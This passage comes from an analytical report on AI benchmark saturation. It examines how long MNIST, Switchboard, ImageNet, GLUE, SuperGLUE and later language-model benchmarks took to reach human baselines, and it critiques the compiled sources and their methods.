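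Contextual AI's 20-year interval for MNIST, which starts in 1998, probably depends on a difference of three test images. In 2012, Cireşan and colleagues' system got 23 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and the usual estimate for people is 20. If Contextual AI used that estimate, as seems likely, the three extra errors added six years to the interval. The system's error count would vary by about five by chance on an equally hard test with different images, so it would be just as reasonable to end the interval in 2012, after 14 years.

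The short intervals are also uncertain, because the sources conflict and some give only calendar years. Kiela and colleagues write that GLUE saturated within a year, but Voronoi dates the passing of the human baseline to 2020, two years after release. Contextual AI repeats the one-year figure and adds that SuperGLUE saturated even faster, but gives no dates. Our World in Data's file records scores by calendar year, which is too coarse to resolve the disagreement. A benchmark counts as lasting one year whether it was published in December and beaten a month later or published in January and beaten 23 months later. This makes little difference for ImageNet, but for GLUE the possible error is as large as the interval.

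The file also has scores from only four of the years before 2009 (1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006), so it cannot show when the best systems improved during most of the first decade.

Our World in Data also renamed the lines after abilities. MNIST became "Handwriting recognition", GLUE "Language understanding" and HellaSwag "Predictive reasoning". The intervals show how long models took to match people on a particular set of questions, under a narrow definition of human performance. With the new names, someone who sees the line for language understanding cross zero could easily conclude that AI understands language as well as people do. Kiela and colleagues had warned against this conclusion. Models that scored above 90% on two tests of inference between sentences could not get above 50% on later rounds of a similar test, which people had written to fool earlier models.

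### Score curves for hundreds of benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, by researchers at the Medical University of Vienna and elsewhere, is by far the largest compilation. It covers 947 tasks, using scores from 2008 to mid-2021 taken from Papers with Code. The study uses ImageNet as its example of continuous growth because the best score kept rising for years after 2015, when ImageNet reached saturation as measured by the human baseline.

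The study examined the shape of each benchmark's progress. Of the 3,765 benchmarks in its collection, 654 had a record of best scores with at least five entries spanning at least a year. These gave 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks have more than one metric. A self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar items close together, sorted the curves into three groups.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
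|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early plateau, with little improvement afterwards | 378 | 35% |
| Long flat stretch, then a late burst | 241 | 22% |

Before sorting the curves, the researchers rescaled each one so that its lowest score was 0 and its highest was 1, then resampled it to a common length. An early plateau in this table therefore does not mean a short life in years. A benchmark that levelled off three months into a one-year record looks the same as one that levelled off two and a half years into a ten-year record, and a plateau at 40% accuracy looks the same as one at 99%.

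The selection rule excludes the benchmarks most relevant to the claim that saturation happens within months. If models solved a test in its first six months and nobody reported a better score later, the study would leave it out because its record would be shorter than a year. The 35% may therefore be too low an estimate of fast plateaus in the whole collection. It could also be too high an estimate of saturation, because the researchers say a plateau can occur when models stop improving, people lose interest, or scores reach the ceiling, and they did not determine which cause applied to each curve.

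If the second and third groups are both counted as having had a long flat stretch, 241 of 619 curves (39%) started rising again before the data ended. Some of the other 378 may have done so since. A researcher who had declared all of these benchmarks saturated when progress stopped would have been wrong about at least 241 of them.

To see when progress came, *Mapping global dynamics* also measures the size of each step in the best score relative to the total gain so far:

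$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Each step is (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁)/(*M* − *A*), where *R*ᵢ is the new best score, *R*ᵢ₋₁ the previous one, *A* the first result and *M* the latest best. If the best scores are 60%, 75% and 80%, the two steps are 0.75 and 0.25. Scores of 60%, 60.15% and 60.2% give the same two steps, so the measure shows the timing of progress but not its size. In language processing, large steps clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. The researchers suggest that language models had improved sharply while benchmarks still had room for higher scores.

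The researchers conclude that benchmarks often level off quickly, especially in recent years. Their yearly map of language benchmarks does show many with no new best score, or no results at all, from 2019 on. However, the field created benchmarks much faster between 2015 and 2018 than before, which would lead to more finished benchmarks some years later even if lifetimes stayed the same. For example, if the field published ten benchmarks a year until 2015 and 100 a year from 2016, and each lasted exactly three years, the number finishing would jump from ten to 100 in 2019. To find out whether lifetimes had shortened, the researchers would have needed to compare benchmarks from different years at the same age, which they did not do.

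Papers with Code also missed many results. To estimate how many, the researchers picked 20 data sets at random and counted 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read 365 of the citing papers and found 14 that reported a new best score. At that rate, the full set would contain about 291 such papers, of which Papers with Code had 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths.

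Missing scores can make an interval look too long or too short. If the website missed the first system to pass the human baseline, the benchmark seems to have lasted longer than it did. If it missed later improvements, the curve flattens and the benchmark seems to have saturated earlier than it did.

Many benchmarks attracted too few results to tell whether they had saturated. Among language data sets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78%. Records of benchmark lifetimes therefore describe a popular minority, on which researchers presumably spent more effort.

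### Counts of solved and saturated benchmarks

Deveci and Ataman found that a model had reached 80% on 27 of 52 benchmarks, but they did not record when. They write that models have surpassed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, but their numbers don't support this. Ten of the 25 unsolved benchmarks were from before 2025, so even if all 27 solved ones were too, models had solved only 27 of 37, or 73%. The claim fits benchmarks from before 2024 better, since only two of those were unsolved.

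The older and newer benchmarks in this sample also tend to cover different subjects. Most of the solved benchmarks test common sense, mathematics, general knowledge or reading. Scores above 80% were rare on programming and on skills specific to language models, such as using tools. After 2023 the three companies took up many new benchmarks in programming and tool use but none in common sense or reading comprehension. The unsolved benchmarks are therefore recent partly because the companies had moved on to harder subjects. Companies also have little reason to adopt a new test that their models already pass, so a recent benchmark in their reports is likely to be unsolved.

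Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports a similar check by the AI Index team, which compared the best score on each of some 50 benchmarks with the previous year's. The best scores had risen substantially in earlier years, but most barely changed in 2022. The best accuracy on ImageNet, apparently with one guess per image instead of five, was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022. By this measure, ImageNet levelled off about 12 years after its release, twice as long as models took to reach the human baseline.

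Parli says the team left some benchmarks out of the report because they had improved so little. This makes sense for a report on progress, but anyone reconstructing benchmark lifetimes from its charts would miss some of the flattest curves. One flat year is also weak evidence of saturation, because many curves in the Vienna collection rose again after a long pause.

Akhtar and colleagues give the most careful definition of saturation, but their study has the same limitation because they recorded the status of 60 benchmarks at only one time. The benchmarks were 1 to 114 months old. Of those under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest.

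Akhtar and colleagues read these figures as a sign that saturation increases with age. The small size of the increase is more interesting. If lifetimes had always been the same, the oldest benchmarks should be saturated far more often than the newest, because they have had years longer to get there. A simple model shows how much more often. Suppose that half of the remaining benchmarks saturate every *m* years. The share saturated at age *a* is then

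$$F(a) = 1 - 2^{-a/m}$$

If the young benchmarks are typically one year old, their saturated share of 42.9% gives an *m* of about 1.2 years. If the old ones are typically seven years old, their share of 54.5% gives about 6.2 years. An *m* of 1.2 years for all benchmarks would mean that 98% of the old ones were saturated, while an *m* of 6.2 years would mean that only 11% of the young ones were. Taken at face value, the weak relation between age and saturation therefore suggests that recent benchmarks saturate much faster. This supports the claim indirectly, and is stronger evidence than the raw count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60.

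This evidence is still far from proof, because the way Akhtar and colleagues chose their benchmarks could produce the same pattern. Most of the benchmarks had to appear in at least five reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and all of them needed a reasonably current ranking. A benchmark that saturated in 2019 had probably dropped out of use by 2022. The old benchmarks left in the sample would be the durable ones, which would lower the saturated share in the oldest group and make old lifetimes look long. The same bias may favour MNIST in the Dynabench chart.

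Small tests can also raise the share of young benchmarks that count as saturated. If the best model scores 55% and the fifth-best 45% on a new test of 100 questions, the saturation index is 0.82 and the test counts as saturated, even though the best model gets 45% of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues found that age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of the index, with larger tests less saturated. They did not publish separate lifetimes for large and small tests, and could not have done so from a single snapshot. The calculation above also treats saturation as final, but the index of the test in this example would fall as soon as one new model pulled ahead.

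The sample is also small. Sixty benchmarks split into three age groups leave about 20 per group, so the difference of 12 percentage points has a standard error of about 16. The data are consistent with no difference and with a difference of 40 points, which would leave much less of a speed-up to explain.

### Curves fitted to recent scores

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, comes closest of the compilations to fitting a trend. He collected the scores of 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though only 42% of the possible scores were available. For five benchmarks, he traced the best score over time and fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-shaped curve that level off at a ceiling.

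He chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each added parameter, so a lower value is better. The table gives the AIC for the better of the two S-shaped curves and for the straight line.

| Benchmark | Best scores on the curve | AIC, S-shaped | AIC, straight line | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 94% |
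| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 43.5 | None |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 36.0 | None |
| HumanEval | 10 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 8 | 16.7 | 29.6 | 92% |

Analysts usually treat a difference of less than two as negligible. By that rule, the data for MMLU and GSM8K are not enough to distinguish a curve that levels off from a straight line, and the data for HumanEval are barely clearer. Only GPQA Diamond clearly levels off. The fitted ceiling of 94% for MMLU is close to the roughly 93% that Lee derives from errors in the answer key, but the agreement may be luck, because the curve has four parameters and was fitted to only seven points. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is 104%, which no score can reach, so the curve gives no usable saturation date.

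MATH is the most informative case. Its best scores rose in a straight line with no sign of slowing. On a benchmark like this, each new leading model gains about as much as before until there is no room left, so anyone who waits for the curve to flatten before starting on a replacement will start late.

Krakauer notes that the benchmarks passed 90%, his threshold for saturation, at different times. He does not compare the intervals with release years, and five benchmarks would be too few to show a reliable trend.

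People who build benchmarks have estimated that saturation now takes much less time than any of these records show. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker says that most benchmarks saturate within months and that the really good ones may last a year or two. In the Dynabench data, only GLUE and SuperGLUE might have saturated in under a year. The estimate could still be right for benchmarks from 2024 onwards, since the Dynabench data end in 2023 and the newer counts don't include intervals. Checking it would require taking all the benchmarks published in, say, 2018 and 2024, including obscure ones, and recording when each reached the same endpoint, if it has.

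## Why MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet stayed useful for a decade or more

In the compiled records, the evidence that benchmarks used to last longer comes from MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet. They came into use at different times between the mid-1990s and 2010, but computers matched or came close to human accuracy on all three between 2012 and 2017. Large neural networks trained on graphics processors set the decisive records each time, so how long a benchmark lasted depended heavily on when it came into use.

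MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet took a long time to saturate in large part because computers were slow and training data was scarce. Their large test sets kept small improvements measurable in the meantime, though all three also stayed in use after they had become poor measures of the best systems.

### MNIST and the value of a large test set

The best system at MNIST's release already read 99.3% of the test digits correctly. That score alone might have ruled the benchmark out, because the same laboratory had earlier dropped a digit collection as "too easy" when systems quickly passed 99% accuracy on it. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, describes three collections that they used before MNIST. The dropped collection was the oldest and had 1,200 digits, written by 12 cooperative friends who put each digit in a box. Six of the writers usually supplied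 the training digits and the other six the test digits, so each system was tested on about 600 images.

Its next test had 2,007 digits cut from handwritten zip codes. As error rates fell towards 3%, or about 60 digits, the researchers became uncomfortable with the statistical uncertainty. The cutting program had also damaged about 2% of the test digits, for instance by cutting off part of a 7 so that it looked like a 1. These damaged digits limited the accuracy any system could reach.

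MNIST's digits came from a competition that NIST, the American standards agency, organised. Census workers had written the training digits and high-school students had written the test digits, and many entrants' systems did much worse on the test digits than on the training digits. Researchers at AT&T made MNIST by mixing digits from both groups.

MNIST was still useful after the best early system reached 99.3% accuracy because its test set had 10,000 images. At an error rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points on 600 digits and 0.1 points on 10,000. That system misread 70 digits, and a drop from 70 errors to 40 is too large to attribute to chance.

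*Learning Algorithms for Classification*, from 1995, already includes the 0.7% error rate on MNIST. Counting from that paper, near-human accuracy took 17 years, three more than if we count from the better-known 1998 paper. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun and Cortes, lists the later results up to 2010, and the last row below comes from Cireşan and colleagues.

| Year | Best error rate on MNIST | Misread images out of 10,000 |
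|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.7% | 70 |
| 2002 | 0.56% | 56 |
| 2003 | 0.40% | 40 |
| 2006 | 0.39% | 39 |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2012 | 0.23% | 23 |

Between 2003 and 2010, the record on MNIST improved by five images. Two equally good systems would typically differ by about nine by chance, so for those seven years MNIST could not show whether a new record holder was better than the old one, and it would have been reasonable to call it saturated in 2006. The 2012 system then made 17 fewer errors than the 2003 one, a gap of about two standard errors, so the test could again detect a difference.

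Most of the ideas behind the 2012 system were old. It used convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, and LeCun's group had used them on MNIST in the 1990s. The main change was the amount of computing. A leading network of the 1990s went through the training images about 20 times, which took two to three days. Each of the 35 networks in the 2012 system went through them about 800 times, which took almost 14 hours on a graphics card, or roughly three weeks for all 35 on a single card. According to Cireşan and colleagues, the best personal computer processors of 2011 were more than 60,000 times as fast as those of 1991, and graphics cards were a further 50 to 100 times faster. On these figures, training all 35 networks would have taken a 1991 computer more than 160,000 years.

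### Switchboard and the search for a human baseline

Switchboard consists of telephone calls in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic. Researchers collected the calls in the 1990s, but later papers report results on a test set from NIST's 2000 evaluation. The test set has about two hours of speech from 40 speakers. A system's word error rate is the number of words it inserts, omits or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.

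For years researchers cited a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no published measurement behind it. Microsoft, where they worked, sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week they added the test calls to the batch without comment. One professional transcribed each call and another corrected the transcript. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9%, compared with 5.8% for Microsoft's system. The test has about 21,400 words, so the difference was roughly 21 words.

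Five months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported a stricter IBM measurement of human error in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three transcribers worked separately, listening to the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague checked each transcript. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% and IBM's system had 5.5%, so Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not yet reached human level.

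The two companies disagreed much more about CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and family. Microsoft measured human error at 11.3%, just above its system's 11.0%, while IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8%. Saon and colleagues attribute most of the difference to omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber. Microsoft had measured professionals at their normal working pace, while IBM's figure is closer to what people can do when they take care. Both are reasonable baselines, but an 11% error rate is about the same as Microsoft's human figure and over 50% higher than IBM's.

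### ImageNet and its yearly contest

The ImageNet contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images from a collection of over 14 million. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the winners' error rates with five guesses per image: 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (AI Impacts gives 15.3%), 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. The organisers retired the classification part of the contest after 2017.

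The human baseline of 5.1% comes from one practised annotator. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, reports that a second annotator had an error rate of 12.0%. It also estimates from 204 images that an "optimistic" human annotator would get 2.4% wrong. People often missed the right answer because they did not know a category existed, a problem with the test format more than with human eyesight.

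*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* made the first published claim to beat the 5.1% figure, in February 2015. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits the network that won the contest later that year. Both date the result to 2015, but the interval changes a good deal with the choice of annotator, as it does with the choice of transcriber for Switchboard.

| Benchmark and start | Human error rate | When a machine reached it | Years |
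|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1995 or 1998 | About 0.2%, an estimate | Nearly, in 2012 (0.23%) | 17 or 14 |
| Switchboard test, 2000 | 5.9%, Microsoft's transcribers | 2016 | 16 |
| Switchboard test, 2000 | 5.1%, IBM's best transcriber | Between March 2017 and June 2022 | 17 to 22 |
| Switchboard test, 2000 | 4%, no known measurement | Not by June 2022 (4.3%) | 22 or more |
| ImageNet, 2009 | 12.0%, second annotator | 2013 or 2014 | 4 or 5 |
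| ImageNet, 2009 | 5.1%, better annotator | 2015 | 6 |
| ImageNet, 2009 | 2.4%, "optimistic" human | By 2017 | 8 at most |

The 2022 Switchboard figure comes from *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022). By any of these human baselines, ImageNet lasted less than a decade. Its reputation for long life comes from the years after 2015, when researchers kept using it to compare models that already made fewer errors than the human annotator, whose error rate was 5.1%.

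The ImageNet contest's test set of 100,000 images helped keep comparisons between networks meaningful. In 2014 the winning network had an error rate of 6.7% and a close rival had 7.3%, a gap of 600 images, or about five standard errors. On the 1,500 images that the better human annotator labelled, the same gap would have been nine images, which could easily be chance.

### Why progress was slow

Researchers in this period usually trained a separate system for each benchmark. Cireşan and colleagues started all their networks from random weights, so a network that could read digits had to be trained from scratch to recognise traffic signs. Their traffic sign system took 37 hours to train on four graphics cards. They estimated that the networks for 3,755 Chinese characters would have taken more than a year to train without their fast graphics code. Only ideas and programs carried over from one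 benchmark to another, and each benchmark needed its own team, time and equipment. General models pretrained on large amounts of text later removed most of this separate effort.

A benchmark's lifetime also depends heavily on when it appears. Cireşan and colleagues' method made half as many errors as people on the newer traffic sign test, but in the same paper it fell just short of the human estimate on MNIST. A test published shortly before such a strong method would have been saturated quickly, even if it had been hard for the systems of the 1990s.

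Labelled data were also scarce, and speech was particularly slow to label. IBM's transcribers needed 12 to 14 hours to produce a first transcript of one hour of audio. Microsoft trained on about 2,000 hours of speech that American research programmes had collected over more than a decade. When Xiong and colleagues trained one network on only 300 hours, its error rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.6% for the same design trained on all 2,000 hours. Training on the full collection would have taken months on one graphics processor, but Microsoft cut that to between one and three weeks by using many.

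Although Switchboard stayed useful for a long time, progress on it was fast once enough data and computing were available. According to Saon and colleagues, error rates had stood at 14% "just a few years" before 2017, and then fell to 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8%. More than half the remaining errors disappeared in a small fraction of the benchmark's life.

The pace of publication also limited how quickly researchers could set new records. ImageNet's contest produced one set of official results a year. In a 2013 contest for reading Chinese handwriting, entrants had to choose two official systems before seeing the test images. *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification* (2013) reports a 4.21% error rate for the best network in that contest, compared with a human error rate of 3.87% measured by the organisers. A team that narrowly missed the human baseline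 had to wait for another contest or publish a result outside it.

Outside the contests, record-setting results were rare too. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 improvements to the best score on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021, an average of fewer than four per benchmark. Even the most active benchmark had only 13. They modelled the size of the improvement after the *t*-th record as

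$$\text{improvement}_t \propto t^{-0.57}$$

Erdil and Sevilla measure improvement on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% counts for more than cutting it from 52% to 51%. On their curve, the tenth improvement is about a quarter of the size of the first. If each new record is a smaller improvement than the last, a benchmark that gets a new record every two or three years will take a long time to reach its ceiling. This explanation is plausible, but Erdil and Sevilla did not test whether more teams would have made the benchmarks saturate sooner. They also inferred that machine learning benchmarks were far from saturated and that sudden large improvements were unlikely. They drew that inference from a period of small steps, and it fits poorly with the large jumps that pretrained models made on language tests.

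### Long use and long usefulness

Later MNIST results show that researchers used it for more than ranking the best systems. LeCun and Cortes recommend it to people who want to try out methods on real data with little preparation. Their list of MNIST results includes five from a single 2009 paper on decision trees and similar simple classifiers, with error rates from 7.7% down to 0.87%, all worse than the best system of 1995. Such experiments were presumably meant to check that a method worked at all and to compare it with similar methods. MNIST suited this purpose because it was small and familiar, and researchers knew roughly what score to expect. A benchmark can serve as this kind of check indefinitely, even after it can no longer distinguish the best systems.

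On Switchboard, mistakes in the reference transcripts came to account for much of the remaining error. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that human transcription is the only ground truth for conversational speech, so transcribers' mistakes end up in the references. Faria and colleagues had a professional linguist check and correct the transcripts. Most of the changes involved contractions, because a script had expanded every one, turning "I'm" into "I am" whether or not the speaker had said it that way.

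The corrected transcripts lowered the error rates of six speech systems by between 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points. The best one, an IBM research system, went from 4.4% to 2.7%, and further changes to the scoring rules brought it to 2.3%. The new transcripts alone helped some systems 0.7 points more than others, while the gap between IBM's 2017 system and its best transcriber was only 0.4 points, so the choice of transcripts could have decided which of them appeared to be ahead. The result was clearer by 2022, when the two best commercial transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% under the corrected scoring, about twice that of IBM's newer system.

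Machines also had an advantage on the test that people did not, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training data. Saon and colleagues write that their models were "very good at memorizing speech patterns" heard in training. They also worried that repeated testing had fitted their system too closely to the test, so they reported results on four other collections that researchers had not used for over a decade. Changes that cut the error rate by 10% on Switchboard cut it by 8% to 12% on these collections. The improvement was real, although error rates on the other collections remained about a third to a half higher than on Switchboard.

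ImageNet has the same problem on a larger scale. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the images that researchers now use to test whether a model's first guess is correct. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One image was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the annotators traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder.

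If 12% of the labels are wrong, a system that always named the right object would score about 88%, yet the best model had reached 91% by 2021. Models trained on ImageNet can score above 88% because their training images are mislabelled in similar ways, and a model that has learned the labellers' habits will sometimes give the same wrong answer as the label. Volkov and colleagues' results support this explanation. With the new labels, models trained in the usual way gained at most 1.2 points, while general models that handle both text and images gained 5 to 6. Part of the increase comes from a more lenient rule that accepts any object in the picture, but that rule applies to both kinds of model, so the difference between them suggests that the old labels had been lowering the general models' scores.

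Single-guess (top-1) accuracy nevertheless remains the most commonly reported score in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues, and most researchers still use the original 2012 labels. When models differ by only a few tenths of a point, their ranking can depend on which one reproduces more of the labeling mistakes. Better labels are hard to make. In an earlier trial on difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted some or all of the model's answer about half the time.

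The three cases are also unusual because people remember them. Of Erdil and Sevilla's 435 benchmarks, 181 had three or fewer record scores. By 1995, AT&T's laboratory had moved on from three other collections of digits, and only the fourth, MNIST, appears in the well-known charts.

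## General pretrained models that saturate many benchmarks at once

In 2012, Cireşan's group trained a new network from scratch for each image benchmark it tried. By 2019, the leading language systems instead started from a few general pretrained models, and improving one of these models raised scores on many benchmarks at once. The time a benchmark took to saturate therefore came to depend less on the people working on that benchmark.

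### How one training run reaches many tests

Pretraining means training a model on a large body of general data before applying it to a particular task. Google's BERT, from 2018, learned by filling in blanks in ordinary text, and Microsoft's DeBERTa learned the same way. In Microsoft's example, "a new store opened beside the new mall", developers hide the words "store" and "mall", the model predicts them, and the original sentence supplies the correct answers. Because nobody has to label the text, developers can use as much of it as they have the computing power to process.

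To enter a benchmark, a researcher copies the pretrained model, adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the copy, which means training it briefly on the benchmark's labelled examples. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT for eight language tasks, using the simplest possible output layer for each and at most ten passes through the examples. Most of the system's command of English came from pretraining and could be reused for the next task.

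Pretraining raised scores substantially on GLUE, a 2018 benchmark that averages results from nine tasks on sentences and sentence pairs. According to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, the best baseline with no pretraining beyond single words scored 63.7. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and BERT scored 80.2.

Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), one of GLUE's nine tasks, shows how training on other data can raise scores on an old test. It is a task in which a system judges whether one sentence follows from another, using questions from competitions described in papers from 2006 to 2009. GLUE's version has only 2,500 training examples. Systems scored about 56% when GLUE came out, little better than guessing between two answers, and 86.3% by the middle of 2019. Much of that gain probably came from MultiNLI, a data set with 393,000 training examples for nearly the same task. In the results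 compiled in *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), BERT scored 70.1% on RTE when fine-tuned on it alone. MT-DNN, a Microsoft variant of BERT fine-tuned on all the sentence-pair tasks together, scored 85.1%.

Later models further weakened the link between a benchmark and the research devoted to it. After GPT-3, prompting often replaced fine-tuning, so testing a new model on another benchmark takes little more than computing time, and the model can set a record on a test its developers did not have in mind.

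### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

The first group of benchmarks to saturate in this way tested English comprehension. Models passed the human baseline on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage of text, in 2018 according to Voronoi, the only source in the compiled records that gives a date. BERT came out late that year, so it is unclear whether a pretrained model or a specialised one got there first. The evidence is clearer for SQuAD 2.0, a harder version from 2018 that adds questions the passage cannot answer. Nangia and Bowman wrote in May 2019 that models built on BERT were already extremely close to human performance on it.

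GLUE has a fuller record. In the table, the GPT and BERT scores and the July 2019 record come from Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | Best system at launch | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| 2018 | BERT | 80.2 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 |
| June 2019 | MT-DNN, several copies combined | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | New leader | 88.4 |

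Nangia and Bowman published a human baseline of 87.1 for GLUE in late May 2019. Crowd workers saw short instructions and 20 practice examples, then labelled up to 500 test items per task, and the majority answer of five workers counted. Less than four weeks after publication, the AI news site Synced (2019) reported that the combined MT-DNN, which scored 87.6, had passed the human baseline. Synced gives the human score as 85.1, but the model's score is above both figures. GLUE lasted about 14 months before a model passed the human baseline.

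Nangia and Bowman call their human baseline conservative. On Quora question pairs, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, models beat the workers by more than 12 points on one measure. The models had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions for the workers that matched the labels. When they kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's lead on some tasks shrank or disappeared. Overall, BERT trailed people by 10.2 points on those items, compared with 6.6 on the full sample.

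Pretraining brought GLUE scores close to the human baseline, but the last few points probably also depended on work aimed at a single task. WNLI, another of the nine tasks, tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, and it has only 634 training examples. In May 2019 no system beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the most common answer, while people scored 95.9%. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues report that within months researchers had raised the machine score to 90.4% by generating extra training data for WNLI. A gain of 25 points on one task in nine adds 2.8 points to the average. If the leading system in July 2019 used such data, as seems likely, it would have scored about 85.6 without it, below the human baseline.

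SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. Its designers asked other researchers for task proposals, received about 30, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. They kept only two of GLUE's nine tasks, RTE and a reworked version of the pronoun task. The best baseline scored 71.5 against a human score of 89.8, and the designers expected the gap to be hard to close.

Language models reached the human baseline on SuperGLUE at the end of 2020. Barnett (2020) posted the question *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* on the forecasting website Metaculus in August of that year. The 37 forecasters who answered collectively predicted 11 March 2021, and the question resolved as 30 December 2020, ten weeks earlier. According to Microsoft, DeBERTa scored 89.9 as a single model and 90.3 as a combination of several on the leaderboard of 6 January 2021. Google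 also had a model above the human score by then.

These dates contradict Contextual AI's statement that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE.

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Spring 2018 | May 2019 |
| Best score at release | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| Gap at release | 17.1 points | 18.3 points |
| Human baseline passed | June 2019 | End of December 2020 |
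| Interval | About 14 months | About 20 months |

SuperGLUE lasted about six months longer than GLUE, although its gap to the human score at release was only about a point wider. Contextual AI's statement might hold for an earlier endpoint, such as coming close to the human score, but Contextual AI doesn't name one. A wrong start date could also explain the discrepancy. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* puts SuperGLUE's release in late 2019, although the paper came out in May. The later date would cut the interval to about a year, roughly the same as GLUE's.

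DeBERTa raised scores on several benchmarks at once. *DeBERTa* compares a smaller version of the model with RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model of the same family that had trained on twice as much data. DeBERTa scored 90.7% on SQuAD 2.0, up from RoBERTa-Large's 88.4%, and 86.8% on the RACE reading test, up from 83.2%. It also gained 0.9 points on MultiNLI. The larger version that passed the SuperGLUE baseline also ranked first on GLUE, with a score of 90.8. Samuel Bowman, who worked on both benchmarks, told VentureBeat that he saw no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin.

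Models with high GLUE scores still lacked some of the skills GLUE was meant to test. GLUE includes sentence pairs that experts wrote to check particular points of grammar and logic, such as double negation. People scored 0.80 on these pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement with the right answers. The best systems in mid-2019 scored 0.42, and on some kinds of question they did no better than chance.

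### Fewer examples, lower scores

BERT's GLUE scores depended heavily on the labelled examples it received for fine-tuning. Nangia and Bowman repeated the fine-tuning with smaller and smaller samples.

| Most training examples per task | BERT's GLUE score | Gap to the human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All (up to 393,000) | 80.5 | 6.6 |
| 5,000 | 75.8 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 70.7 | 16.4 |
| 500 | 68.5 | 18.6 |

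BERT nearly saturated GLUE, but when limited to 500 examples per task, it scored below the best system at GLUE's launch, which had no such limit. If GLUE had allowed only 500 examples per task, BERT would have appeared to make almost no progress on it.

This supports Contextual AI's view that the move from fine-tuning to prompts made the curves after GPT-3 slightly flatter. It is impossible to say how much the move added to the four years HellaSwag took to saturate, because the BERT experiment still used hundreds of examples and a different kind of model.

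The flattening was bound to be temporary. Once models could do well from a prompt, prompting made it easier to run every model on every test, and a single release could pass several thresholds on the same day.

### GPT-4 and the reasoning models

OpenAI's GPT-4 saturated many benchmarks at once in March 2023. Its MMLU score was about twice GPT-3's, and it scored above 90% on GSM8K. That year, Contextual AI described HellaSwag as "basically solved". HumanEval took longer to saturate, at least when measured against the human baseline.

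The benchmarks were of very different ages when GPT-4 arrived.

| Benchmark | Released | Age in March 2023 | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2019 | About 4 years | Human baseline passed |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 30 months | GPT-4 above 80%, just below the expert baseline |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 15 to 26 months | GPT-4 above 90%, people still ahead |
| HumanEval | 2021 | 15 to 26 months | People still ahead |

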